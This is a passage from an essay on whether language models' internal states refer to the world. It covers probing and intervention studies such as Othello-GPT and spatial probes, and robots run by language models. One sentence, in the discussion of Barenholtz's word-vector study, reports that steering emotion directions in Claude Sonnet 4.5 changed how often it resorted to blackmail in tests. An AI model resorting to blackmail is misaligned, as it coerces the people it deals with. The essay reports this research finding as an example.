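Their view implies that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference. They consider CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions, a poor candidate for reference because its training gives it no function that involves the world. This is hard to reconcile with their argument about prediction. Tracking whether a photograph shows a dog helps CLIP find the right caption, just as tracking the board helps the other network find a legal move. Either both kinds of training can select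 for tracking facts about the world, or they need another reason to treat the two kinds differently.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a body makes a difference only if training uses it. In a later commentary, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they single out recent vision-language-action models, whose training keeps internal states because those states help a robot act successfully. Attaching an already trained language model to a robot does not have this effect.

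### Truth or agreement

Critics doubt that preference training selects for truth. Raters reward answers they believe, and sometimes answers that merely please them. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* accepts teleosemantics but concludes that states formed in pretraining represent which words occur together, and that later training directs those states towards human beliefs. If all the raters wrongly believed that a poisonous mushroom was safe, training would reward the model for calling it safe, and a state that tracked the raters' beliefs would do better than one that tracked whether the mushroom was poisonous.

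Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that accuracy is an explicit standard in this training, and they restrict their claim to subjects where developers have emphasised it. The reply is fairly convincing in the mushroom example, because the field guide's contents depend on what happened to people who ate the mushrooms. Children are in a similar position, since a parent correcting a child can only reward what the parent believes, yet we don't conclude that the child's word "dog" is about the parent's beliefs. Unlike the model, though, a child also meets dogs, and those encounters can reveal mistakes by either the child or the parent.

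The objection has less force against training on checkable tasks. When developers reward a model for writing a program that works, the reward depends on what the program does, not on anyone's opinion of it. The same is true when a robot is rewarded for picking up a cup. The selection condition is therefore easier to meet here than in the preference training on which Coelho Mollo and Millière mainly rely. But learning to write working programs gives a model no new information about mushrooms, so this reply applies to only some of its words.

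### Borrowed information

All of a text-only model's information about mushrooms comes from people, which is why Harnad thinks such systems depend on the grounding of others. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that most of us have never been near enriched uranium, yet we can think and talk about it because other people have told us about it. They distinguish how a state got its meaning from whether it has any. A state that acquired its meaning with human help could still have that meaning when nobody is interpreting it.

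This seems right for any single word, but a text-only model learns all its words this way, and people don't. In the commentary, Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that this complete dependence is a substantial difference from the biological case. They don't think it prevents reference, and under their two conditions it doesn't, since neither requires direct contact. The dispute is therefore about whether the conditions leave something out. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

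One of the commentary's readers, Wojciech Kryszak, asked what separates a model from an ordinary industrial controller, whose internal states engineers also adjust until it behaves successfully. By the two conditions, the difference may be small. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they claim little for representation. Cells in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing or understanding anything about them, and the same may be true of a model's states. If their argument works, it shows that a model's states refer, but not that the model understands anything, so it leaves Searle's main question unanswered.

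### Which thing a state is about

Selection rules out some strange interpretations. Training didn't keep a model's state for cats because of anything to do with cherries, so we have a reason not to apply Putnam's exchange of cats and cherries to it. But selection doesn't decide between things that always occurred together. Dretske discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets. Oxygen is toxic to these bacteria, and in the northern hemisphere the magnets pull them down towards mud that contains little of it. We could say that the magnets represent the direction of magnetic north, or of water without oxygen. The magnets carry information about north most directly, but Millikan chose the oxygen-free water because the bacteria need it.

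State A raises the same difficulty because it might represent that a mushroom is poisonous, that eating it has made people ill, or that field guides list it as poisonous. If all three were true of the same mushrooms throughout training, each could explain equally well why training kept the state.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that such worries are misguided if we treat a theory of representation as a scientific theory meant to explain behaviour. That is reasonable for bacteria, since biologists can explain how they swim without settling the matter. It is a less satisfying answer to Harnad, who wanted to know whether a machine's word for horses is about horses. In the commentary, they suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly "alien", because training may have led it to divide up the world differently from people. In that case a model's word "poisonous" could refer to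 poisonous things because of the people the word came from, while the state that produces the word is about something slightly different.

They also expect a good theory to predict what happens when researchers change a state. If someone switched on state A for a harmless mushroom, the model should call it poisonous, advise against cooking it and recommend a doctor to anyone who had eaten it. If only the word "poisonous" were affected, that would suggest that the state concerns only the word.

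## What experiments find in models trained on text and on images

Researchers have tested real networks in the way imagined for the mushroom state, by reading a state out of a model's activations and then changing it. The best-known experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and used models much weaker than today's. Later studies have extended some of the results and cast doubt on others.

### Probes and interventions

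To build a probe like the one that Huang and colleagues used on planning questions, researchers run many inputs through a network, record its activations at some layer, and pair each record with the right answer, which they know from another source. They train the probe on some of these pairs and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, and the probe learns the list of numbers w and the single number b. In this example, a positive score means that a disc on a game board is black. If x = (3, 1), w = (1, −2) and b = 0, the score is 3 − 2 = 1, so the probe classifies the disc as black.

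An accurate probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the network uses it. For this reason, Millière and Buckner call decoding "merely correlational". A powerful probe might also compute the information itself instead of finding it in the activations. If the activations contained only a list of the moves so far, the probe could learn the rules of the game and work out the board from the list.

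In an intervention, researchers change a network's activations partway through its calculation and let it finish. In the example, they could replace (3, 1) with (2.6, 1.8), which changes the score to −1 and the probe's output to "white". If the network then outputs moves that suit a white disc, it was using the information the probe detects. The output has to change in the predicted way, because damage to almost any part of a network changes its output somehow.

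### A board known only from its moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used both methods on a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the mover's own. The trapped discs change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which discs are black. The network trained on 20 million random legal games, each written only as a sequence of square names such as C5 and D6, and never received the rules or a picture of the board.

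Othello-GPT's first choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% after Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

At the best layer, a probe in the form of a small neural network was wrong about only 1.7% of the squares. The same kind of probe was wrong about at least 25% when applied to an untrained network. The researchers then changed the activations in small steps until the probe reported that a single square had changed:

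x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's answer is from the altered board, and α sets the size of the step. The researchers had to change the activations at several successive layers, because later layers otherwise partly restored the old board from information that the change had not reached. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. On boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. These results are the best evidence, because the network could not have copied its answers from a similar game.

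Linear probes did badly in this study, with errors above 20%, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a linear representation of the same board. The earlier probes were trained to detect "black" and "white", while the network represented discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player about to move is white. No weighted sum of "belongs to the player about to move" and "black is about to move" can express this, so a linear probe for "black" fails even though the information is there in a simple form. A probe can therefore fail just because researchers looked for the wrong property.

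Later studies differ on how complete the network's model of the game is. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the tests to several other language models and supports the claim that they learn the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) instead tested how trained models adapt to new tasks. A model that had learned the board should adapt easily to other tasks that depend on it, but the Othello model relied on heuristics. In a similar test in physics, a transformer did not recover the law of gravitation. These findings are compatible with the intervention results, because a network can track the discs well enough to choose legal moves without organising everything it learns around them.

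The Othello results are strong evidence against the view that predicting sequences can produce only a list of surface correlations. They fit the teleosemantic idea that training keeps a state because it tracks something. They also illustrate the limit Putnam showed by exchanging cats and cherries. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees turns every legal game into another legal game. The network can therefore learn how the squares relate to each other, but it can't learn from the random games which corner is the top left.

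### Programs whose steps are missing

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested a claim about computer code similar to Bender and Koller's. They trained a model on 500,000 short programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. Each program followed five pairs of grids that showed the world before and after it ran, but the text never showed the steps in between. Given new pairs of grids, the model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

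As the model wrote each instruction, probes used its activations to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to its starting point, and whether it was facing an obstacle. The strongest probe scored 82.3%. But the activations might have contained only a list of instructions, and the probe might have learned to work out the robot's path from that list.

Jin and Rinard tested this by giving the instructions new meanings. In one version, "turn right" meant "move forward", and "move" meant "turn left". They recalculated where the robot would be and trained new probes on the same activations. If the activations held only a list of instructions, the new probes should do as well as the old ones. The strongest probe's score fell to 76.1%, and a simpler probe's score fell from 79.1% to 66.7%. In a version that swapped only left and right, the strongest probe lost just 1.7 points.

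The activations therefore fit the real meanings better, but the small losses suggest that a powerful probe can work out much of the meaning itself. Jin and Rinard call their method an intervention, but they changed the meanings and not the activations, so their experiment doesn't show that the model uses the robot's position to write the program.

Bender and Koller had accepted that a learner might get meaning from programs paired with tests, provided its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard's model was not equipped in this way, so the result counts against that condition. However, the model's text included the grids that the programs acted on, so learning how "move" changes a grid does not by itself connect the word to anything outside the text.

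### The layout of colours

Colour is harder to convey in text, because nobody can put the look of red into words. But people can say which colours look alike, and scientists have arranged colours in a space called CIELAB, where greater distances correspond to greater perceived differences. Its three dimensions run from dark to light, green to red, and blue to yellow.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the CIELAB colour space with the vectors that three language models produced for 18 common colour words. They tested, across all pairs of words, whether colours that look similar also have similar vectors. When the words appeared in sentences such as "the red skirt is there", the best layer of BERT gave a rank correlation of 0.24. This means that if we pick two pairs of colours at random, the pair that is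 more alike in CIELAB also has the more similar vectors roughly 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

So text carries some information about how colours look, but capturing most of it doesn't require a large model. Vectors from fastText, a much simpler method based on which words occur together, reached 0.23. In a second test, Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from the vectors to CIELAB and subtracted the score of a control with shuffled colours. BERT then scored 0.76 and fastText 0.72.

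In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a few examples could connect the structure a model learns from text to something outside it. They showed models what "left" means in a grid made of text characters, then tested related words, such as "right", in a similar grid, and did the same with colours. The smaller models mostly failed, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, extended the mapping to several concepts it had not been shown. Patel and Pavlick suggest that a text-only model may learn enough structure for a few examples to ground its other concepts.

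This supports the reply to Putnam that a few anchors could fix what many other words refer to, if the anchors are connected to things. In this experiment the anchors were connected to things only weakly or not at all, because the grid was also text. The layout also doesn't refute Chalmers's claim that a system without senses can't fully grasp red.

### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tried to extract a map of the world from Llama 2, a family of text-only models. They gave the models 39,585 place names, one at a time, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They measured success by R²:

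R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than guessing the average. The largest model reached 0.91 for places in the world, 0.84 for the years historical figures died, and 0.36 for places in New York City, many of which are obscure.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that the map might have come from the probe rather than the model. If the model represented only which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's coordinates and look accurate. So they left whole countries out of the probe's training. The probe then usually placed a missing country in roughly the right direction from the others, but not at the right position. They also found single neurons whose activity followed location or date. When they held the activity of one "time neuron" at a fixed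 value, the model's predictions of the decade of a song, a film and a book changed. This is causal evidence that the neuron affects the model's predictions of dates, but it doesn't show that the model uses a whole map or timeline.

In *World Properties without World Models* (2026), Barenholtz repeated the probing with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. He averaged the vectors of the words in each place's name. He also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name. The table shows the results for places that had an article vector.

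| | R² (latitude / longitude) | Typical error | Ordering within countries, north to south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 |

The last column is a correlation, so 1 would be a perfect ordering. The language model is clearly better, especially in its typical error. But guessing the average coordinates of each place's country gives an R² of about 0.96, so most of the published accuracy could come from sorting places into countries. The words near a place's name often suffice to identify its country. The vectors for eastern place names are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those for western place names are closer to American universities such as Purdue. When Barenholtz left a continent out of the probe's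 training, every method did worse than guessing the average.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) helps explain why such simple vectors work. Methods of this kind learn from how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

M = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / ½(P₁₂ + P₁P₂)

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of each word, and P₁₂ is the probability of finding both together. If two city names each have a probability of 0.01, the pair would have a probability of 0.0001 by chance. If the cities are neighbours and the actual probability is 0.0003, M is 1. If they are far apart and it is 0.00005, M is about −0.67. When a continuous quantity such as location governs these numbers across a whole vocabulary, the paper shows that a linear probe can be expected to recover it without the model having to construct a map.

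Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack models of the world. The largest model he tested has seven billion weights, and Llama 2 is three years old. He also points out that word vectors can't reproduce the results of interventions. For example, researchers found directions for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and changing them altered how often the model resorted to blackmail in tests. In 41% to 51% of cases, static vectors were enough to identify which of twelve emotions a story was about, even though the story never named it, but they can't show whether a model uses such a state.

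His results favour the distributional view of meaning, because the words that appear around a name contain a surprising amount of geographical information. They weaken the case for teleosemantics here, because a probe's accuracy is not evidence that training selected a state for tracking location. The case for the Othello board is much stronger, because researchers changed the network's internal representation of the board and the network then produced the right moves for the changed board.

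### What people know without sight

People who have been blind from birth also learn about colour without seeing it. In 2019, Marina Bedny and her colleagues asked blind and sighted adults to sort animals by shape, skin texture and colour and to order them by size. The two groups agreed substantially about everything except colour.

The pattern of answers suggested that blind people inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was and where it lived. They might expect a bat to have a mammal's fur and a bird's shape, for instance. If they had learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, colour should have been the easiest for them, because sighted people find it the easiest to put into words.

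In 2021 the group found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow, but reasoned about colour in the same way. Blind and sighted adults both expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to share a colour more often than two cars, and both could explain why, even for invented objects. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, cite this line of research as evidence that people can form rich concepts from language without the relevant sense.

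This makes it less plausible that a concept must come from the sense it concerns, and favours accounts on which much of a word's meaning lies in the inferences the word supports. But it isn't evidence about learners with no senses, because blind people still touch bananas, hear cars and stop at junctions. Harnad can therefore say that their colour words inherit grounding from other words.

### Which human ratings models match

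Xu and colleagues tested how much models can learn about words from language alone, using about 4,442 words. Earlier studies had asked people to rate how exciting they find a word such as "flower", how easily they can picture it, and how much they experience it by smell and through actions of the torso. The researchers gave four models the same instructions. They classed GPT-3.5 and PaLM as trained on text only, and GPT-4 and Gemini as trained on images too.

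In the most demanding comparison, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's ratings resembled an individual person's ratings less than two people's ratings resembled each other. The table shows the number of cases in which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Kind of rating | Cases tested | Model did no worse than a person |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a particular sense or action | 28 | 16 |
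| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 |

All six sensory and motor successes came from GPT-4. A second analysis compared whole patterns of ratings, checking, for example, whether pasta is closer to noodles than to roses. For the two GPT models, the match was only slightly lower for the senses but much lower for actions. For the two Google models, it was much lower for both.

The models trained on images matched people's ratings better on properties related to vision. They also matched better on touch and on how easily a thing can be pictured, so learning from images may help with more than sight. However, GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of that training. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), suggested that access to only some of the senses might be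 enough for human-like concepts.

Ratings describe experience, and a model can learn that people smell flowers without smelling one itself, so close agreement with human ratings would not satisfy Harnad, who requires a system to recognise and handle flowers. The poor agreement about actions doesn't prove that a body is necessary, because people seldom write about what their torso does and the information may be missing from the text. The results fit Chalmers's view that a lack of senses affects some concepts much more than others.

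Newer models still differ from people when questions are more open-ended. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked 21 models to list properties of abstract concepts, a task on which people mention feelings, social situations and bodily experience. No model's pattern of answers correlated with people's above 0.37, whereas people's agreement with each other set a ceiling above 0.9. The models came closer when the researchers asked for explicit ratings. The study also found internal features related to these kinds of experience in Google's Gemma models. At least some of the relevant information seems to be present, but the models don't use it as people do.

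### Learning words from pictures

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of recordings from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match video frames to the words people were speaking at the time. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

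This result supports part of Harnad's proposal, since a network learned to pick out kinds of things from ordinary experience without a list of correct labels. It doesn't meet Taddeo and Floridi's condition, because adults supplied the words. The network also never acted, whereas the child chose much of what the camera recorded by looking at and picking up toys.

Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas found in 2023 that adding images helped models learn word meanings mainly when the models had little text to train on, and that the advantage largely disappeared with more text. Images and text seem to carry some of the same information, so a model with enough of one gains less from the other. That may be why a text-only model can learn so much, though it needs far more words than any child hears.

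### Whether vision and language models converge

If images and text carry the same information, models trained on either might organise it in the same way. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models improve, their representations approach a shared picture of the reality behind their data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

A common test uses photographs with captions. Researchers give the photographs to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each item i, they find the k most similar items according to each model and measure the overlap:

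alignment = average over i of |N_vision(i) ∩ N_language(i)| / k

Suppose k is 10. If 3 of the 10 photographs closest to a picture of a cat have captions that are also among the 10 closest to the cat picture's caption, the overlap for that item is 0.3.

Four studies from 2026 put the hypothesis in doubt in its strong form:

- *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that much of the apparent convergence in overall structure came from the models' size and number of layers. Agreement about which items are close neighbours survived the correction.
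- *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the overlap drops as researchers add more items. Among a thousand pictures, a cat's nearest neighbours may just be other cats. Among a million, they may be cats in the same pose, which a caption may not mention. Longer captions helped, but only up to a point.
- Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, found that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. They trace this to the data, so they don't expect larger models to remove it. Combined models whose parts were better aligned also failed less often.
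- *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that better language models still align better with vision models if the captions are clean and informative. But the alignment remained far below that between two models of the same kind.

The last result partly contradicts *Back into Plato's Cave*, which found that the trend levels off for recent language models. The quality of the captions may explain the difference. In either case, text and images lead to partly similar neighbourhoods but not to the same overall representation.

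This matters for the argument that one pattern of relations fits many worlds. If the maps learned from text and from images matched in full detail, and in only one way, a program could pair words with pictures without seeing any examples, much as researchers have matched the vocabularies of two languages. The evidence supports a more limited claim, that text narrows down which things its words could be about but seems to leave out much of the detail needed to identify them.

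### How a scene comes to affect a word

Most of these studies compare models after training. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, tracked how the connection between a thing and its name formed during training. They used transcripts of adults talking with young children, which included notes about what was happening. Each word had one token for the notes and another for speech. The tokens for "book" in the notes and "book" in speech were as different as those for "book" and "giraffe", so the model had to learn the link.

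They then tested 100 nouns. In one condition, the notes mentioned a child asking for a new book, and the child's next words were "I love this". In the other, the notes mentioned a toy instead. They measured how much the matching note helped:

G = average of log [P(spoken "book" | note mentions book) / P(spoken "book" | note mentions something else)]

If the matching note raises the probability of "book" from 1% to 4%, the logarithm for that case is log 4, or about 1.4. G rose steadily as the transformers trained. At first, the words with the largest gains were mostly those whose two tokens had often occurred near each other. Later, this co-occurrence explained less and less of the gain, although the gain kept growing. The LSTM, an older type of network, learned which tokens occurred together but hardly used the notes to predict speech.

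In the transformers, the link depended on a few attention operations in the middle layers, which carried information from the note to the position where the model predicts the spoken word. When Wu and colleagues switched these operations off, the probability the model gave the right word fell by roughly half. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen operations in the same layers made almost no difference.

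The notes are still text, and Wu and colleagues accept that this part of the study can be seen as being about how symbols connect to each other, so they repeated it with photographs. A vision network trained without any text turned each photograph into vectors, and for the mismatched condition an image generator painted over the object. The gain was smaller, but similar attention operations appeared, and, as before, switching them off hurt the predictions more than switching off random ones. The researchers found operations of the same kind in LLaVA, a full-size multimodal model, but did not test whether it depends on them.

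Floridi and colleagues take such causal evidence to show a more layered way of circumventing the grounding problem, because people produced the material the model learns from. This human contribution explains where the link between image and word came from, but the link now works without an interpreter. The part of a photograph that shows a dog makes the model more likely to write "dog", and we know which parts of the network carry the effect. This meets the information condition for reference. It probably meets the selection condition too, since training strengthened these operations because they helped predict words from what the image showed. Harnad would still object that the model can't do anything with the dog.

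## Robots that run on language models

A robot can act on the things its words refer to. It can pick up a cup, carry it to the table and find out what happens to the spoon. Wheeler observed in 2008 that many people think the ultimate test of any answer to the frame problem is whether engineers could use it to build a robot that solves or avoids the problem. Roboticists had offered answers to both the frame problem and the grounding problem well before language models could control a robot.

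### Looking again instead of remembering

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Rodney Brooks argued that a robot can use the world as its own model instead of storing a description of it, because the world is always up to date and contains every detail. He added that the robot only has to sense the world in the right way and often enough. Such a robot stores no sentence about the spoon that could become false. After moving the cup, it looks at the table and sees the spoon there.

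Brooks's group built a robot called Herbert that collected soda cans around their offices. One part of its program drove the robot until a can was in front of its arm, but sent the arm no signal that a can was there. The arm's program monitored the wheels and extended the arm when they stopped turning. The hand closed when something came between its fingers. Each part responded to what it sensed at that moment.

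Dreyfus, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, said that such robots only finesse the frame problem because they respond to "fixed isolable features of the environment, not to context or changing significance". Herbert's hand would close on a can whether it was empty or someone was still drinking from it, because the designers had decided in advance what mattered.

Looking again also doesn't help with things the robot can't see, such as a spoon in a closed cupboard, and it shows what an action does only after the robot has acted. Dennett's first robot could have looked at the wagon repeatedly and seen the bomb on it, but it still needed to infer, before pulling the wagon, that the bomb would come along. Brooks's idea therefore saves a robot much of the work of updating its beliefs, but the robot still has to predict what its actions will do.

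### Words that robots invent

In 2008 the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper called *The Symbol Grounding Problem Has Been Solved. So What's Next?* He meant that researchers now knew enough to build groups of robots that make up their own words and connect them to what they sense. The robots do this by playing naming games. A game about colours runs roughly like this:

1. Two robots look at the same few coloured objects, and one of them, the speaker, picks an object without revealing which.
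2. The speaker finds a colour category that fits this object and none of the others. If it has no such category, it creates one.
3. It says the word it most strongly associates with that category, or invents a word if it has none.
4. The hearer finds its own category for the word and points to the object that fits.
5. If the hearer is right, both robots strengthen the link between word and category and weaken the links to competing words. If it is wrong, the speaker points to the right object and the hearer learns from that.

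Suppose the speaker has two words for the same reds, "bolima" and "tagu", each with a score of 0.5. When a hearer understands "bolima", the speaker might raise its score to 0.6 and lower the one for "tagu" to 0.4. The speaker will say "bolima" next time, so more robots will learn it. After thousands of games, most of the group uses the same word for the same colours.

Taddeo and Floridi objected that Kismet's trainer supplied the word "green". The naming games avoid this, since no person chooses the words or decides which shades count as red. But the designers wrote the rules, including what counts as success, so the robots would probably still fail Taddeo and Floridi's condition. In *Which Symbol Grounding Problem Should We Try to Solve?* (2015), the philosopher Vincent Müller examined Steels's proposal and concluded that we have to rethink what the problem is and the role of a system's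 goals in it. Steels's robots don't have to find ripe fruit or stop at red lights, so a colour word is useful to them only for playing the game.

Steels showed that robots can connect words to categories without a human teacher, which is part of what Harnad asked for. But it is too strong to call the symbol grounding problem solved, because Harnad also wanted a system that could use its words as widely as people do. Robots that run on language models instead start with a huge vocabulary learned from people, and engineers still have to connect it to a camera and a hand.

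### Choosing among skills

In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google used a language model to choose the actions of a kitchen robot. When someone asks for help with a spilled drink, a language model may suggest using a vacuum cleaner, even if the robot has none. Their system, SayCan, restricts the model to a list of skills the robot has learned and takes into account how likely each is to work at that moment.

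First, the language model scores each skill by the probability that its description would come next in the text, after the instruction and the steps taken so far. Then a second network uses what the robot senses to estimate the chance that the skill would succeed. This network learned by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the average reward it expects from a skill equals the skill's chance of success. SayCan multiplies the two numbers:

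score(skill) = P(skill | instruction, steps so far) × P(success | skill, what the robot senses now)

Suppose someone says "I spilled my tea, can you help?" and there is no sponge in view.

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
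| Pick up the cup | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 |

SayCan starts by finding a sponge, whereas the language model alone would start by trying to pick up one that isn't there. SayCan then adds "find a sponge" to the text and scores every skill again. With the sponge in front of the robot, picking it up might score 0.70 × 0.85, or about 0.60, which would easily be the highest score. The process repeats until "done" scores highest.

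Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It chose a suitable series of skills for 84% of the instructions and successfully carried out 74% of all 101. Without its estimates of whether each skill would succeed, it chose a suitable series for only 67%.

SayCan reassesses the scene before every step, much as Brooks recommended, but it estimates only whether a skill would work, not what else the skill would do. In Dennett's story, pulling the wagon out of the room is very likely to succeed, and nothing in the instruction to fetch the battery would lead the language model to give it a low score. SayCan would multiply two high scores and bring the bomb out along with the battery. The language model can also miss changes in the scene, because it receives only a list of steps. If the sponge slips out of the robot's hand, the list still includes picking it up.

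Newer language models can process camera images directly. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared ways of controlling a two-armed robot with GPT-6 Astra. The model succeeded in 25% of attempts when it selected preset motions from text descriptions. On a harder test of selecting objects, it succeeded in 90% of attempts when it controlled the robot from camera images, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. The model had both more information and more freedom of movement in the second test, so we can't tell which made the difference.

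### From images to motor commands

A vision-language-action model generates a robot's movements directly from camera images and instructions, rather than choosing from a list of skills. One of the first was RT-2, which Anthony Brohan and colleagues at Google described in 2023. They took a model already trained on images and text from the web and trained it further on a mixture of web and robot data. The robot data came from 13 robots in an office kitchen over 17 months, and paired camera images and instructions with the movements that carried out those instructions.

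To make a language model produce movements, Brohan and colleagues turned them into tokens. Each command to the arm consists of a few numbers, such as how far to move the hand in each direction, how far to turn it and how far to close the gripper. They divided the range of each number into 256 steps. For a movement a between a_min and a_max, the step is approximately:

n = 255 × (a − a_min) / (a_max − a_min)

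If the hand can move up to 10 cm left or right, a movement of 5 cm to the right becomes 255 × 15/20, or about 191. The model learns to predict "191" after the image and the instruction, just as it learns to predict the next word of a caption. When the model controls the robot, a program turns its tokens back into a movement, the robot moves slightly, and the camera takes a new picture. The largest version repeated this cycle one to three times a second.

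From the web, RT-2 learned what many objects look like and what people call them, and from the robot data it learned how to move the arm. It could move a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, although the robot data included no demonstration of this. When asked for something to use as a hammer, it picked up a rock. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, it succeeded about 62% of the time, roughly twice as often as Google's earlier robot model. But it did not learn new kinds of movement from the web, so web pages about folding towels would not have taught it to fold one if the robot data contained no folding.

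Google DeepMind (2025) combined this design with a planner for long tasks such as sorting objects. The planner is a reasoning model that also estimates progress and can search the web. It sends each step in ordinary language to a vision-language-action model, which moves the robot. Unlike SayCan's language model, the planner can use visual input to judge whether a step has worked.

### What robots could do by late 2026

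Google DeepMind released the vision-language-action model Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. In a proof of concept, it controlled the humanoid robot Apollo 2 on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), the robot sorted loose metal brackets into containers with a 96% success rate. A separate reasoning model tracked the overall job, so it had to keep account of what the robot had already done.

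This result is impressive for a robot on a working production line, but hard to interpret precisely. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of trials or how long they took. If the 96% applies to single brackets, a robot would fill a tray of ten without a mistake only 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). The relevance problem also hardly arises in this task, because the engineers knew beforehand which parts, containers and order would matter. Wheeler says AI researchers usually sidestep the frame problem this way.

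Google also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks. The Chinese outlet 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists some of the results:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on the table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon | 0% | 70% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
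| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

General-purpose language models have improved just as quickly. The robotics company XDOF tests them on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6%, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 量子位. The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

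In the humanoid test by Artificial Analysis, each model first practises a task five times and keeps only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, but its results varied widely by task. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor. Those three tasks and walking, where every model reached its destination every time, account for 40 of its 61 successes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

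These results come from a factory, robot workstations and a simulator, which are much more predictable than homes. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence published tests of its model π0.5 in real homes that were not in the training data. The robot put dishes in the sink, put clothes in a laundry basket and wiped up spills, sometimes working for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. The training data included recordings of mobile robots in about 100 other homes, and performance improved as the company added more homes. This suggests that much of a robot's ability to work in an unfamiliar home comes from training on data from many other homes.

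Models have become much stronger since then, but their reliability is still limited. Playground found that the best robot controller of November 2026 succeeded at least 80% of the time on 43% of the tasks in five benchmarks, up from 25% of the tasks three months earlier.

### Why the robots fail

A robot can fail to bring someone a cup for different reasons, only some of which involve the frame problem.

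| Kind of failure | With the cup and spoon | Example from a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | It doesn't see the spoon | Its own arm hides the spill it should wipe |
| Motor control | It grips the cup badly | It can't fit a puzzle piece into its slot |
| Missed side effect | It tilts the cup and the spoon falls out | It bumps into something while reaching |
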